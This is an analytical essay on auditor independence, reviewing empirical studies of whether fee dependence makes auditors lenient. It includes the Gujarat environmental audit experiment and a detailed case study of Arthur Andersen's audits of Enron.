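Besides having larger discretionary accruals, these companies did more "classification shifting", which means labelling ordinary running costs as one-off charges. If Harrow moved $3 million of wages into the cost of closing a factory, its total profit would stay at $40 million, but its profit from selling pumps would look $3 million higher. *Future nonaudit service fees and audit quality* reports that the effect was strongest among companies with powerful reasons to manage their earnings. This is some evidence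 against a coincidence, since those companies would put more pressure on their auditors. But researchers can see only the contracts that clients eventually signed, and have to assume that the auditor expected them during the audit.

An auditor considering a going-concern opinion also has future income at stake. *Auditor Fees and Auditor Independence* (Blay and Geiger, 2013), which used data on struggling companies from before the 2008 financial crisis, is the exception among the American studies of these opinions. According to Hossain, Monroe and colleagues, it found that more important clients were less likely to receive one.

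Fewer warnings don't always mean worse audits, though. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange later reported results they considered consistent with Blay and Geiger's, but they also found that auditors who earned higher non-audit fees decided more accurately when to warn. Some of the missing warnings may therefore have been false alarms that better-informed auditors avoided.

### Clients that can leave together

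An auditor's other clients normally discourage leniency because they might leave after a scandal. But clients who would leave along with an angry client encourage it. In the earlier example, an auditor with 50 equally profitable clients had *Q* at stake with each one and expected to lose about 1.2*Q* by giving way. Suppose one director sits on the audit committees of Harrow and another of the auditor's clients. If a dispute with Harrow has more than about a 22% chance of costing the auditor the second client too, the auditor can expect to lose less by giving way.

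Hossain, Monroe and colleagues tested this with Australian companies that shared both an audit partner and an audit committee member with another company. For each company, they calculated the share of the partner's audit fees that came from the companies linked to it, leaving out its own fee. They then compared this share with first-time going-concern opinions. Their sample had 2,232 yearly observations of struggling companies, 252 of which had such a link.

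The larger the share from linked companies, the less likely the partner was to issue a going-concern opinion (estimated coefficient −3.89, p = 0.008). The share averaged 17.8% among the linked companies. A share of that size would reduce a company's chance of receiving the opinion from 15.9%, the average for the whole sample, to about 8.6%. This is a large effect compared with Reynolds and Francis's estimate for important clients, which implied an increase of one percentage point.

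Linked companies could differ from others in ways that affect the audit opinion. To reduce that risk, Hossain, Monroe and colleagues matched 223 linked companies with 223 similar ones that had no links, and found a slightly stronger effect. They also found signs of leniency in discretionary accruals, though this effect was smaller and less certain. When they compared each company with itself over time, the accruals effect was significant only if they left out the partner's first year with the client. They note that this comparison is weak because few companies gained or lost a link.

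The going-concern result is also based on only about 33 first-time going-concern opinions, or 13.1% of the 252 linked observations. And the explanation requires a director to side with management against the auditor, although an audit committee is supposed to protect the auditor from management. Hossain, Monroe and colleagues argue that directors may do so because they have incomplete information or want to keep their seats. Chief executives can influence whether directors are reappointed, and some companies may prefer a director who asks few questions.

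Clients that don't share directors can still be linked by a shared source of referrals. In 2013, the Australian body that sets ethical standards for accountants warned about auditors who receive many clients from a single source, particularly when those clients are small, self-managed pension funds. An auditor with 100 such clients looks well diversified, but if one adviser referred 60 of them, that adviser can threaten most of the auditor's income.

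### Which conditions recur?

The evidence for leniency is broadest where enforcement is weak and an individual auditor depends on a client, with support from both China and Taiwan. The Norwegian and Belgian results suggest that a shortage of lawsuits alone does not lead to leniency. Small audit firms were lenient in Taiwan but apparently not in the United States, so firm size may matter mainly where enforcement is weak. The evidence on local profit-sharing comes from a few large American firms, and only one paper links non-audit fees to worse audits of private companies.

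The result for future consulting also rests on one paper, from the United States, and the result for linked clients rests on one from Australia. Both deserve more weight than a single paper usually would, because the papers measured income that an auditor could lose beyond the client's current fees. Most studies of client importance leave that income out, so they could miss leniency towards a client that pays little now but could bring the auditor much more income or take it away.

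## Could the studies miss leniency, and what do experiments add?

Most research on listed companies found that auditors treat important and unimportant clients alike, or are stricter with the important ones. These findings are reassuring only to the extent that the tests would have detected leniency if it existed. Leaving out future income is only one way a study could miss it.

The simplest problem is random measurement error. Harrow's discretionary accruals of $3 million are a model-based estimate of what its managers chose. Random errors in that estimate make a study less precise, so it needs more companies to detect the same effect. Errors in the measure of client importance are worse because they shrink the estimated effect. If half the variation in measured importance is random error, the effect estimated by a simple regression will on average be half as large as the real one. This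 problem is especially likely in studies that estimate fees from clients' sales.

A regression can also miss an effect by fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. Brown, Falaschetti and Orlando (2008), in *Auditor Independence and Earnings Quality*, point out that consulting may help an audit more than it harms it at some levels of spending but not at others. Suppose auditors find and report 70% of errors at clients that buy no consulting, 80% at clients that buy a moderate amount, and 70% at clients that buy twice as much. The straight line that best fits these points is flat, so a researcher who relies on it will conclude that consulting makes no difference. Using methods meant to avoid such problems, Brown and colleagues found stronger evidence than earlier studies had that dependence on consulting fees lowers the quality of reported earnings, though they thought the effect might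 be small.

Most of these studies also rely on published documents, which show only the outcome of negotiations between managers and auditors. Suppose Harrow's managers propose accounts that overstate profit by $2 million, and the auditor accepts them. Managers at a less important client propose an overstatement of $6 million, and the auditor makes them remove $4 million. Both companies publish profits that are $2 million too high, although the auditor accepted all of Harrow's overstatement and only a third of the other company's. The Chinese study of audit adjustments, which did find signs of leniency, is a rare exception to this reliance on published documents.

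Auditors and clients choose each other. An accounting firm that distrusts a large company's managers can decline the audit, and has good reason to, because a scandal there would be expensive. Its important clients will therefore tend to be companies with honest managers and careful accounts. Researchers can control for debt and past losses but not for the auditor's private opinion of the managers, so they may credit strict auditing for good accounts that are due to the clients themselves.

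Leniency can also remove companies from studies of going-concern opinions. If an auditor lets an important client report a small loss as a small profit, the client may drop out of the sample of distressed companies.

### Rare failures in a large sample

Rare leniency would be hard to detect even without these problems. Suppose a researcher studies 4,000 companies, half of them important to their auditors. Auditors are lenient with 1% of the important clients, or 20 companies, and each of the 20 inflates its profit by 10% of its assets, a gross misstatement. That raises average discretionary accruals among the important clients by only 0.1% of assets. If accruals have a standard deviation of 10% of assets, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of about 0.3%, three times the effect. The researcher would need more than 300,000 companies for an 80% chance of detecting the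 effect.

Going-concern opinions are not much better at revealing leniency. Suppose a sample has 2,439 distressed companies, as Reynolds and Francis's did, half of them are important clients, and 9.2% of each half deserve the opinion. If auditors withhold it from 12 important clients that deserve it, or 1% of all important clients, the rate among important clients falls to 8.2%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between the two halves about 40% of the time.

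Yet a few cases can cause most of the harm, even though each would count in a regression as one company among thousands. WorldCom, an American telecoms company, cut its reported profits by $9 billion after its accounting scandal, according to *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006).

The archival evidence still has considerable value. Noise tends to hide an effect, but it seldom produces a significant one in the opposite direction. Reynolds and Francis found such an effect for accruals, and Gaver and Paterson found one for insurers' reserves. The measures also have different sources of error. A bad model of accruals doesn't affect going-concern opinions, and neither affects what an insurer eventually pays on its claims. Some samples were also much larger than those in the examples. The Norwegian study had 42,296 observations, enough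 that a gap of one percentage point would probably have been detectable.

Together, these results make widespread leniency towards important clients unlikely where enforcement is reasonably strong. They do less to rule out selection, because every measure would also look better if auditors avoided dishonest large companies. They are also weak evidence about rare failures, which barely change an average.

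Some measures deserve more weight than others. DeFond and Zhang (2014), in *A review of archival auditing research*, observe that researchers have many measures of audit quality and little guidance on choosing among them. They also stress that audit quality is hard to separate from the quality of the company's own accounting. Rajgopal and colleagues tested the popular measures against the auditor failings alleged in 141 SEC enforcement releases and 153 investor lawsuits about violations between 1978 and 2016. Restatements consistently predicted the six most common allegations.

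Restatements may have had that success partly because they often prompt lawsuits. Still, they are a better-tested sign of a bad audit than the accruals that most studies of client importance use. One of the studies that found leniency, the British one by Ferguson and others, used restatements.

### Bias that auditors may not notice

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the experimenter decides who works for whom. They can also test whether auditors favour clients without meaning to, which the condition *Q > p(λR + L)* leaves out. Moore and colleagues argue in their 2006 article that deliberate corruption is probably the exception and unconscious bias is far more common. They describe a gradual process they call "moral seduction". In the first year, Harrow's auditor might accept an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow. The next year it accepts something slightly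 worse, partly to justify its earlier decision. In the third year it approves a clear breach, hoping Harrow will fix the problem before the next audit, and by the fourth the two are covering it up together.

Moore and colleagues also respond to the accounting industry's point that nobody had found an audit tainted by consulting. They argue that proving this in a particular case is nearly as hard as proving that smoking caused a particular person's lung cancer. They add that biased auditors who sincerely believe their judgements will never write an incriminating memo. But unbiased auditors wouldn't write one either, so the absence of such memos doesn't show whether auditors were biased.

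Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, looked for the bias directly by giving five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors from one of the four largest firms. Half read that the company in each case had hired them as its auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor (p = 0.037). The company's auditors also put more favourable figures on the disputed items, but that difference was not statistically significant.

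The auditors had no money at stake and had reason to watch for bias. All had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had just collapsed, and their consent forms were titled "Auditor independence and bias". Real pressure from a client might therefore have a larger effect. On the other hand, the experiment had no neutral group, so part of the gap may reflect extra caution on the investor's behalf rather than leniency towards the company.

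The other two experiments used members of the public to find out what causes the bias. In one, 112 people worked in groups of four, made up of a buyer and a seller of an invented company and an adviser to each. After advising their clients, the advisers privately estimated the company's value. They could earn an extra $3 by coming within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. The sellers' advisers gave an average of $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

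Some advisers received a fixed fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some whatever future business their client chose to give them. The form of payment had no significant effect on their private estimates. In the final experiment all advisers received a fixed fee, and the estimates of those who had got to know their clients did not differ significantly from those of advisers who never met them. Taking a side seemed to be enough to bias their estimates. However, each experiment had only 56 advisers across six conditions, so it could easily have missed an effect of pay or of knowing the client.

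If auditors behave like these advisers, studies of client importance have a serious limitation. An auditor that favours every client because the client hired it may favour a small client as much as a large one. A researcher comparing the two would then find no difference and could conclude that auditors are independent, even though all of them are slightly biased.

Pay did seem to matter to experienced partners. In *The Effect of Partner Compensation Schemes and Generally Accepted Accounting Principles* (Trompeter, 1994), 54 audit partners judged hypothetical disputes with clients. In one case, the client wanted to report a higher value for its investments, which directly violated the rules. In a less clear-cut case, the client wanted to record a fairly small expense for customers who would not pay their bills.

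Trompeter found that partners whose pay depended more closely on keeping clients were less likely to insist on reducing the reported profit. But Trompeter couldn't assign pay schemes at random, so other differences between the partners' firms may explain this result. Partners were also more likely to insist when the accounting rules were specific, which fits Magee and Tseng's argument about threats of dismissal.

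On a real audit, colleagues usually check the partner's work, which could correct the bias seen in experiments. Trompeter suggests that reviews by a second partner differ between firms and may offset differences in pay. TUM (2020), a research summary from the Technical University of Munich, reports that strong performance pay can lower audit quality, but that mutual monitoring and central controls may limit the harm. Such checks might explain why *Going-Concern Opinions*, which followed up Trompeter's finding in real audits, found no direct effect of partners' pay.

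Whether a review helps depends on the reviewer. Moore and colleagues' 2006 article cites research in which people reasoned more self-critically when they had to answer to a respected expert whose views they couldn't guess. People who know what their audience wants tend to look for reasons to agree with it. A second partner who also hopes to keep Harrow as a client would therefore be a weak safeguard. The firm's leaders can also overrule its reviewers, as Andersen's leaders did over Enron.

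Researchers disagree about how much evidence reform should require. One critic, Nelson, wanted more data before any change to the auditing system. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier than reform. Their experiments make bias plausible but can't show how often it gets past a firm's checks and changes a published opinion.

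### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed real auditors' incentives and checked their reports against independent measurements. Since 1996, industrial plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who should visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its air emissions and waste water. On paper, the system already limited an audit firm to three years in a row with the same plant and let the regulator withdraw the firm's licence for false reports.

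Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these safeguards had largely failed. Late in the experiment, they had independent engineers repeat auditors' measurements at a sample of plants still under the old system. For particulate air pollution, the auditors had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% over it. The auditors had reported 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

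Some of these auditors were probably saving money as well as pleasing their clients. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Auditors probably invented some readings instead of measuring. If they did this for large and small clients alike, a study of client importance would have missed it.

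The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- Each plant had to use an auditor that the researchers picked at random.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of a fee from the plant.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
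- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' checks. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new system, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining the scheme.

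This is strong evidence that auditors' honesty can respond to incentives. It is less relevant to unconscious bias. An auditor who makes up a smoke reading knows that it is false, but one who accepts Harrow's interpretation of an ambiguous contract may not know that it is wrong, and nobody can check it by measuring again.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the comparison plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that gap, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine because the plants had long records of violations.

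The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator's penalties gave them the strongest reason to act. The regulator ordered or threatened to shut down plants in more than 70% of its responses to readings over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of those to readings up to one and a half times the limit. More honest audits may therefore have little effect on behaviour that the regulator doesn't punish.

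The experiment doesn't show the effect of changing only the source of payment, because it also changed who chose the auditor, how much the auditor earned and whether anyone checked its work. The accuracy bonus came a year later, but only for plants that already had the other changes. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects. Testing every combination of the four parts would have meant dividing the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too few to give meaningful results.

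Some evidence suggests that checks and bonuses had effects of their own. Pollution readings in the audit reports had been falling at plants under the new system, but they jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. Audit firms that had recently had a reading checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, even though those plants still chose and paid them. Both findings are less secure than the main results, because the researchers did not randomly assign eligibility for the bonus, and they describe the evidence on checks as tentative.

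Central payment might have achieved little by itself. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor that reported more pollution than the plant wanted would risk losing the next year's audit. Random assignment removes that threat, but without checks a plant could still bribe its auditor, and an auditor on a low fee could still save money by inventing the readings.

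## Did dependence on Enron lead Arthur Andersen to fail?

One bad audit barely changes an average, so statistical studies are little help in explaining the most notorious audit failure of their period. Enron, a Houston energy company, was the seventh-largest public company in the United States before it filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. At a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing soon afterwards, Representative Greenwood said that more than 4,000 employees had lost their jobs and $70 billion in wealth had vanished. Arthur Andersen, one of the Big Five accounting firms, had given Enron a clean opinion every year. Investigators later published some of Andersen's internal emails and risk ratings, so outsiders can follow part of the private discussion that researchers normally cannot see.

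The most detailed early description of Enron's accounting is in *Report of Investigation* by Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), usually called the Powers Report. All three were Enron directors, though Powers and Troubh joined the board only after the events they investigated. Andersen let them see only some of its working papers and would not let them interview the staff involved. Deloitte & Touche, one of Andersen's competitors, advised them on accounting. Andersen's managing partner, Andrews (2002), in *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002*, dismissed the report as a self-review that protected Enron's leaders by blaming others. The report's amounts and dates, many of them from Enron's own records, are more reliable than its judgements about who was at fault.

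### Counting an unpaid promise as capital

In 2000, many of Enron's investments in other companies were losing value, and Enron would normally have had to report the losses. It avoided this with four entities called Raptors, which promised to pay Enron if certain investments fell in value. Three of the Raptors held mainly Enron's own shares, or rights to receive them, which Enron had supplied. The fourth held shares in the same company whose shares it was insuring.

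Suppose Harrow Pumps owns $10 million of shares in a start-up. It sets up a shell company and gives it $10 million of Harrow's own shares in return for a promise to cover any loss on the start-up shares. Those shares then fall to $4 million. Harrow reports no loss because the shell owes it $6 million, but the shell can pay only with Harrow's shares. Harrow's shareholders have lost $6 million that the accounts don't show.

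An accounting rule let Enron treat each Raptor as a separate business if an independent investor controlled it and kept an investment worth at least 3% of the Raptor's assets at risk. The investor was LJM2, a partnership run by Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. LJM2 put $30 million into each Raptor and got about $40 million back within six months. Powers and colleagues doubted that LJM2 then had enough left at risk to satisfy the rule. They calculated that Enron reported $1.5 billion of pre-tax profit between July 2000 and September 2001, before the cost of closing the Raptors, and would have reported $429 million without them.

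The Raptors were complicated, but one mistake in accounting for them was simple. If Harrow issues $10 million of new shares to someone who gives it only a written promise to pay later, it has no more cash than before. It should subtract the unpaid amount from its shareholders' equity, which is what it owns minus what it owes. Equity then stays the same until the cash arrives.

Enron instead counted such promises as new equity. It recorded $172 million this way in April 2000, when it sold shares to the first Raptor. In March 2001, it sold two other Raptors rights to more shares for promises worth $828 million. The March deal also let Enron report a loss of only $36.6 million when the Raptors were $504 million short of what they owed it.

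Enron's equity was now overstated by $1 billion. Enron's accountants told the committee that Andersen had approved the March entries, though Andersen apparently disputed this. But Andersen had given a clean opinion on the accounts for 2000, which included the first $172 million of the overstatement. Accountants at both companies recognised the error in August 2001. The correction made up most of the $1.2 billion cut in equity that Enron announced that October, and Enron was bankrupt within seven weeks.

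### What Andersen's partners knew

Andersen had recognised for years that Enron's accounting was risky. A U.S. Senate subcommittee that examined the role of Enron's board found that Andersen had put Enron in its "Maximum" risk category in 1999 and 2000. David Duncan, who led the Enron team, and four other partners signed the second rating. Their comments described aggressive profit targets and transactions that put "form over substance".

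Duncan did pass on some of this. In February 1999, he met with the audit committee of Enron's board, and he wrote in his notes for the meeting that many of Enron's practices "push limits" and that others might take a different view. His colleague Thomas Bauer later confirmed, through a lawyer, that they had discussed this with the committee. According to the subcommittee, Andersen recommended no changes and no director asked for any. The audit committee's chairman, Robert Jaedicke, testified that he didn't recall the phrase, and that Andersen usually expressed comfort with the transactions when the directors asked.

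On February 5, 2001, 14 senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an email summarising the meeting, they discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, his earnings from his partnerships, and whether Enron was disclosing enough about them. They decided to keep Enron because Andersen seemed to have the right people and processes to manage the risk. Press accounts of the email add that the partners thought Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year. Andersen described the discussion as a standard annual review, according to The Independent's *Andersen considered dumping Enron a year ago*. Even if it was routine, the discussion shows what worried senior partners before they signed off the 2000 accounts.

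A week later, Andersen's lead partner told the audit committee that the firm had reviewed the disclosures about these partnerships and would issue a clean opinion. In DeAngelo's terms, this looks more like a failure to report than a failure to detect. Andersen may have failed to detect the $1 billion error in equity, since there is no sign that anyone at the firm noticed it before August.

Andersen's own specialists may have tried to stop at least one of Enron's schemes. By December 2000, two of the Raptors owed Enron more than they could pay, so Enron was about to record a loss in its annual accounts. It arranged for all four Raptors to guarantee one another's debts for 45 days, long enough to cover the end of the year. Andersen's local team wrote in a memo that it had consulted two partners in the Chicago office about this. An amended version, dated October 12, 2001, adds that the partners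 had said Enron could not use the guarantee to avoid the loss.

If the amended memo is accurate, the local team went ahead against the advice of the people meant to check its work. But someone amended the memo just as Enron's accounting was unravelling, when the Chicago partners had good reason to want an objection on file. According to Powers and colleagues, experts in Chicago had also apparently helped approve the Raptors in general.

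Carl Bass, a member of Andersen's central group of accounting specialists, also objected to some of Enron's transactions. Andersen reportedly removed him from Enron matters in early 2001, after Enron complained about him.

### How much Andersen had to lose

Enron is usually reported to have paid Andersen $25 million for audit work and $27 million for other work in 2000. The total of $52 million was roughly 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. If Andersen's margins were similar on all its work, its other clients were together worth about 166 times as much as Enron. Under the earlier assumptions of a 5% chance of exposure and the loss of half its other business if exposed, Andersen's expected loss from giving in to Enron, before any damages, was about four times what it would lose if Enron left.

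These incentives look very different for the Houston office. Under the same assumptions, giving way to a client is profitable if that client provides more than about 2.4% of the income that the decision-maker cares about. Enron would have been below that level only if the Houston office earned more than $2.1 billion a year, about a quarter of the whole firm's revenue. That is hardly plausible, because Andersen had 65 American offices with listed clients. Duncan, who led the Enron team, must have depended on Enron even more than his office did.

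| Whose income? | Enron's share | Would giving way pay, without lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|
| Andersen worldwide | About 0.6% | No |
| Houston office | Almost certainly above 2.4% | Yes |
| David Duncan | Higher still | Yes |

Fee dependence can therefore explain why Duncan and the Houston office might have been lenient. It less easily explains why 14 senior partners kept the client, unless most of them also depended on Houston's income. The expected growth in Enron's fees makes little difference for the firm as a whole, because even $100 million a year would have been only about 1.2% of Andersen's revenue. That growth would matter much more to the Houston office, where the new work might nearly double the fees from Enron.

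Senior partners may also have thought that exposure was very unlikely. If they put the chance at 1% rather than 5%, the firm's expected loss falls to about 0.8 times what it had at stake with Enron, and even the firm as a whole would expect to gain by giving way. They may equally have done no such calculation and, as the experiments on bias would suggest, sincerely believed that the accounting was defensible.

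Andersen became stricter in September 2001. It made Enron reverse the $1 billion of equity. It also told Enron to record most of the cost of closing the Raptors as a charge against profit, rather than as goodwill, an asset on the balance sheet. Lord Wakeham, an Enron director, told the subcommittee he was shocked that the firm had repudiated its own earlier advice.

The condition *Q > p(λR + L)* can explain the change, because the chance of exposure had risen. Enron's chief executive had suddenly resigned in August, and CNN/Money (2002) reports that Sherron Watkins, an Enron employee who had warned of accounting problems, was in touch with an Andersen executive on August 20. A company in trouble also has fewer future fees to offer. But an honest auditor that had just found a large mistake would have done the same, so this episode is weak evidence of the motive for the earlier approvals.

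### The shredding and the trial

On October 22, 2001, Enron announced that the SEC had asked for information about Fastow's partnerships. Duncan called a meeting the next day, according to The CFO's *Andersen threatened by email*, and Andersen's staff began destroying large numbers of Enron documents. An email on October 12 had reminded staff of the firm's policy on keeping documents, which also required them to discard certain papers. A source told CNN/Money that, by Duncan's account, nobody had specifically told the Houston auditors to destroy documents, but they took the policy to mean getting rid of "all extraneous stuff".

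Andersen dismissed Duncan in January 2002, and Enron dismissed Andersen on January 17. Federal prosecutors charged the whole firm with obstruction of justice in an indictment dated March 7, which they made public a week later. A jury convicted Andersen in June. By then many clients had left, and the firm stopped auditing listed companies that August.

An appeals court upheld the conviction, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned it on May 31, 2005. It did so because the trial judge's instructions had not made clear that the jurors had to find that Andersen knew it was doing wrong, according to eDiscovery Law's *Supreme Court Overturns Arthur Andersen’s Conviction for Destroying Enron-Related Documents* (2005). Hasnas points out in *The Significant Meaninglessness of Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* that the decision could not revive a firm that no longer existed.

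The case against Andersen was about the shredding, not the audits, so neither the conviction nor its reversal proves that the firm was corrupt or innocent. The shredding is also weak evidence of fee dependence, because Enron had little future income to offer by late October and the staff were more likely to be worried about lawsuits and regulators. It matters mainly because it may have destroyed evidence of why Andersen approved the accounts.

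### Explanations other than the fee

Between 1997 and 2001, Andersen charged Enron $5.7 million for advice on Fastow's partnerships and a related entity called Chewco. These fees may have mattered more than the $27 million Andersen charged for non-audit work in 2000. About $1.3 million of the $5.7 million was for work on the Raptors, equal to about nine days of Andersen's fees from Enron in 2000.

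Andersen would hardly have risked its reputation for $1.3 million. The work mattered because Andersen was auditing transactions it had helped to design. To object to the Raptors at the end of 2000, it would have had to tell Enron that the advice it had just sold was wrong. Enron's directors saw this arrangement as a safeguard. Jaedicke testified that Enron paid Andersen "some pretty hefty fees" partly so that it would be involved from the start and get the accounting right. Later research found that insurers' reserves were less reliable when their auditor also provided actuarial services, which suggests that the directors were mistaken. Reviewing its own work could make an auditor lenient even with a client that provided a tiny share of its income.

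Weak punishment for earlier failures may have contributed to Andersen's failure at Enron. Andersen had approved the accounts of Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company, for 1992 to 1996. Cahan, Zhang and Veenman (2011), in *Did the waste management audit failures signal lower firm-wide audit quality*, recount that the SEC accused Andersen of issuing false and misleading audit reports, and that the case ended in a permanent injunction against further violations of securities law. Andersen also paid a civil penalty of $7 million, about seven weeks of Enron's fees. If Andersen expected a similar penalty over Enron and a 5% chance of exposure, the expected cost was $350,000.

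That calculation leaves out shareholders' lawsuits, which can cost an auditor far more than a regulator's fine. The size of the penalty also can't have encouraged Andersen to approve the Raptors, because the SEC settled the case in June 2001, after those approvals. The delay could have encouraged them, because more than four years passed between the last of the bad audits and the settlement, which made punishment look slow and uncertain. The injunction may even have helped make Andersen stricter that September, because another violation would now be more serious.

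Some of the errors look like ordinary incompetence. Chewco, which an Enron employee managed, bought half of an Enron investment partnership in 1997. An outside investor should have had at least 3% of Chewco's capital at risk, but none did. As a result, Enron eventually had to put the partnership's debts on its own balance sheet, going back to 1997. Powers and colleagues point out that Enron had every incentive to follow the rule, and they couldn't tell whether Enron's staff or Andersen had been careless. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that the firm had simply been wrong in 1999 about a similar entity connected with another of Fastow's partnerships.

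Simple error could also explain fairly well why $1 billion of unpaid promises was counted as equity. Trompeter's experiment suggests that an auditor who wants to please a client would normally give way where the rules are vague. Counting a promise as equity broke a specific rule, and anyone who reviewed the entry properly could have seen that. However, an auditor used to approving a client's schemes may stop reviewing them properly, so careless work doesn't rule out dependence as an underlying cause.

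Andersen's partners had discussed Fastow's conflict of interest and the disclosures in detail, so simple error is a poor explanation for the guarantee of December 2000 or the clean opinion of February 2001. They knew about the problem, though their judgement of it may have been honest.

Morrison (2004), in *Rush to judgment*, defends Andersen more strongly. She argues that people blamed the firm before the facts were available, and that the facts did not support the theory behind its destruction. Many people did reach a verdict early, and Enron's managers and directors clearly deserve much of the blame. But Andersen's own risk ratings and February email are hard to reconcile with the idea that Enron simply deceived the firm.

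### Andersen's other clients

If Andersen had a lax culture, its other clients should have had worse accounts than similar companies with different auditors. If the problem was its dependence on Enron, the two groups' accounts should have been about equally good.

Eisenberg and Macey (2004), in *Was Arthur Andersen Different?*, compared how often the large clients of the major accounting firms had to restate their accounts. Later writers generally cite the study as finding no significant difference between Andersen's clients and the others. That is evidence against a culture of leniency throughout the firm. But restatements are uncommon and reflect only the errors that are discovered, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. An average for the whole firm could also hide a problem in one office.

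Krishnan (2005), in *Did Houston Clients of Arthur Andersen Recognize Publicly Available Bad News*, studied clients of Andersen's Houston office, which audited Enron. Their profits reflected public bad news more slowly than those of Houston companies audited by the other large firms. Suppose newspapers report in November that one of Harrow's largest customers is close to collapse. A careful company would set aside money for the unpaid bills in its December accounts, while a less careful one might wait until the customer defaulted.

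This suggests that the trouble in Houston went beyond Enron. Most of the office's clients must have been much less important to it than Enron was, so dependence on each one's fees can't easily explain why these clients were slow as a group. A lenient local culture, weak supervision from headquarters or less skilled staff would explain it better. Dependence on Enron could still have contributed indirectly, for example if the office promoted partners who had learned to keep Enron happy. The difference may also come from Andersen's Houston clients, which may have been in different businesses from the other firms' clients or had more aggressive managers. Comparing companies in the same city doesn't remove those differences.

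Krishnan's result is compatible with Eisenberg and Macey's. The office would be a small part of a firm-wide comparison, and companies can be slow to recognise bad news without ever having to restate their accounts.

### What Enron can show about fee dependence

The Enron case is a good counterexample to Judge Easterbrook's view that a large firm would not risk its reputation for one client's fees. Andersen as a whole had far more to lose than Enron's fees, yet it signed accounts that worried its own senior partners. Either the people deciding cared more about the Houston office's income than the firm's, or they thought the risk was small.

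The case doesn't show that Andersen was lenient because of the fee. To know that, we would need to see how the same partners would have treated the Raptors at a client that paid $2 million a year instead of $52 million. Enron also became famous because it failed. When auditors stood up to equally important clients, Congress had no bankruptcy to investigate, so their emails never became public. We can't estimate how often large fees lead to leniency by studying only the cases that ended in disaster.

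The best direct evidence of fee dependence would be a decision that Andersen changed because Enron threatened to take its business elsewhere. The closest known example is the removal of Carl Bass. If the reports are right, Andersen took Bass, a critic, off the account because Enron disliked him, as fee dependence would predict. But Andersen could have removed him to settle a quarrel between colleagues, and the partners who made the decision may not have known how much the fees influenced them.

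## Do auditors lose business when their failures become known?

Judge Easterbrook assumed that an accounting firm caught hiding a fraud would lose far more business than any one client was worth. In the condition *Q > p(λR + L)*, that loss depends on *λ*, the share of quasi-rents from other clients that an auditor loses after exposure. The earlier examples assumed that *λ* was a half. Some researchers have looked for evidence of this loss in share prices, testing whether investors trust an auditor's other clients less after a scandal. Others have counted the clients that leave.

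### Andersen's other clients in the stock market

An event study estimates how much of a change in share prices is due to a particular piece of news. Suppose Harrow Pumps' shares usually move by 1.2% when the market moves by 1%. Over three days when its auditor is in the news, the market falls by 1% and Harrow's shares fall by 3.2%. The market's fall accounts for 1.2 percentage points, and the remaining 2-point fall is Harrow's abnormal return. That fall may have an unrelated cause, such as the loss of a customer, so researchers average the abnormal returns of all the auditor's clients and expect unrelated effects to cancel out.

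On January 10, 2002, Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed Enron documents. In *Shredded Reputation*, Chaney and Philipich (2002) measured how the share prices of 284 other Andersen clients changed over three days. They fell by about 2%, and those of the Houston office's clients fell by about 4%, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies’ market value* (2002). Chaney and Philipich could not show that investors were reacting to the non-audit fees clients paid Andersen. Investors may have doubted Andersen's work in general, regardless of these fees.

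The university put the cost at $37.1 million, but that was the average loss per client. Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) calculate in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal* that the total was over $10 billion. They also doubt that Andersen's reputation explains much of the loss, because oil prices fell sharply on the same days and Andersen's clients were in a different mix of industries from those of the other large firms.

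Averaging across clients doesn't remove the effect of news that hits many of them at once. If energy shares fell by 10%, and energy companies made up a quarter of one firm's clients and a tenth of another's, the first firm's clients would do 1.5 percentage points worse on average even if investors ignored the auditors. The problem is worse in Houston, the centre of the American oil industry. Nelson and colleagues found that oil prices and industry mix explained both the overall fall and the larger one in Houston. They also found little sign of a reputation effect around two other Enron-related events.

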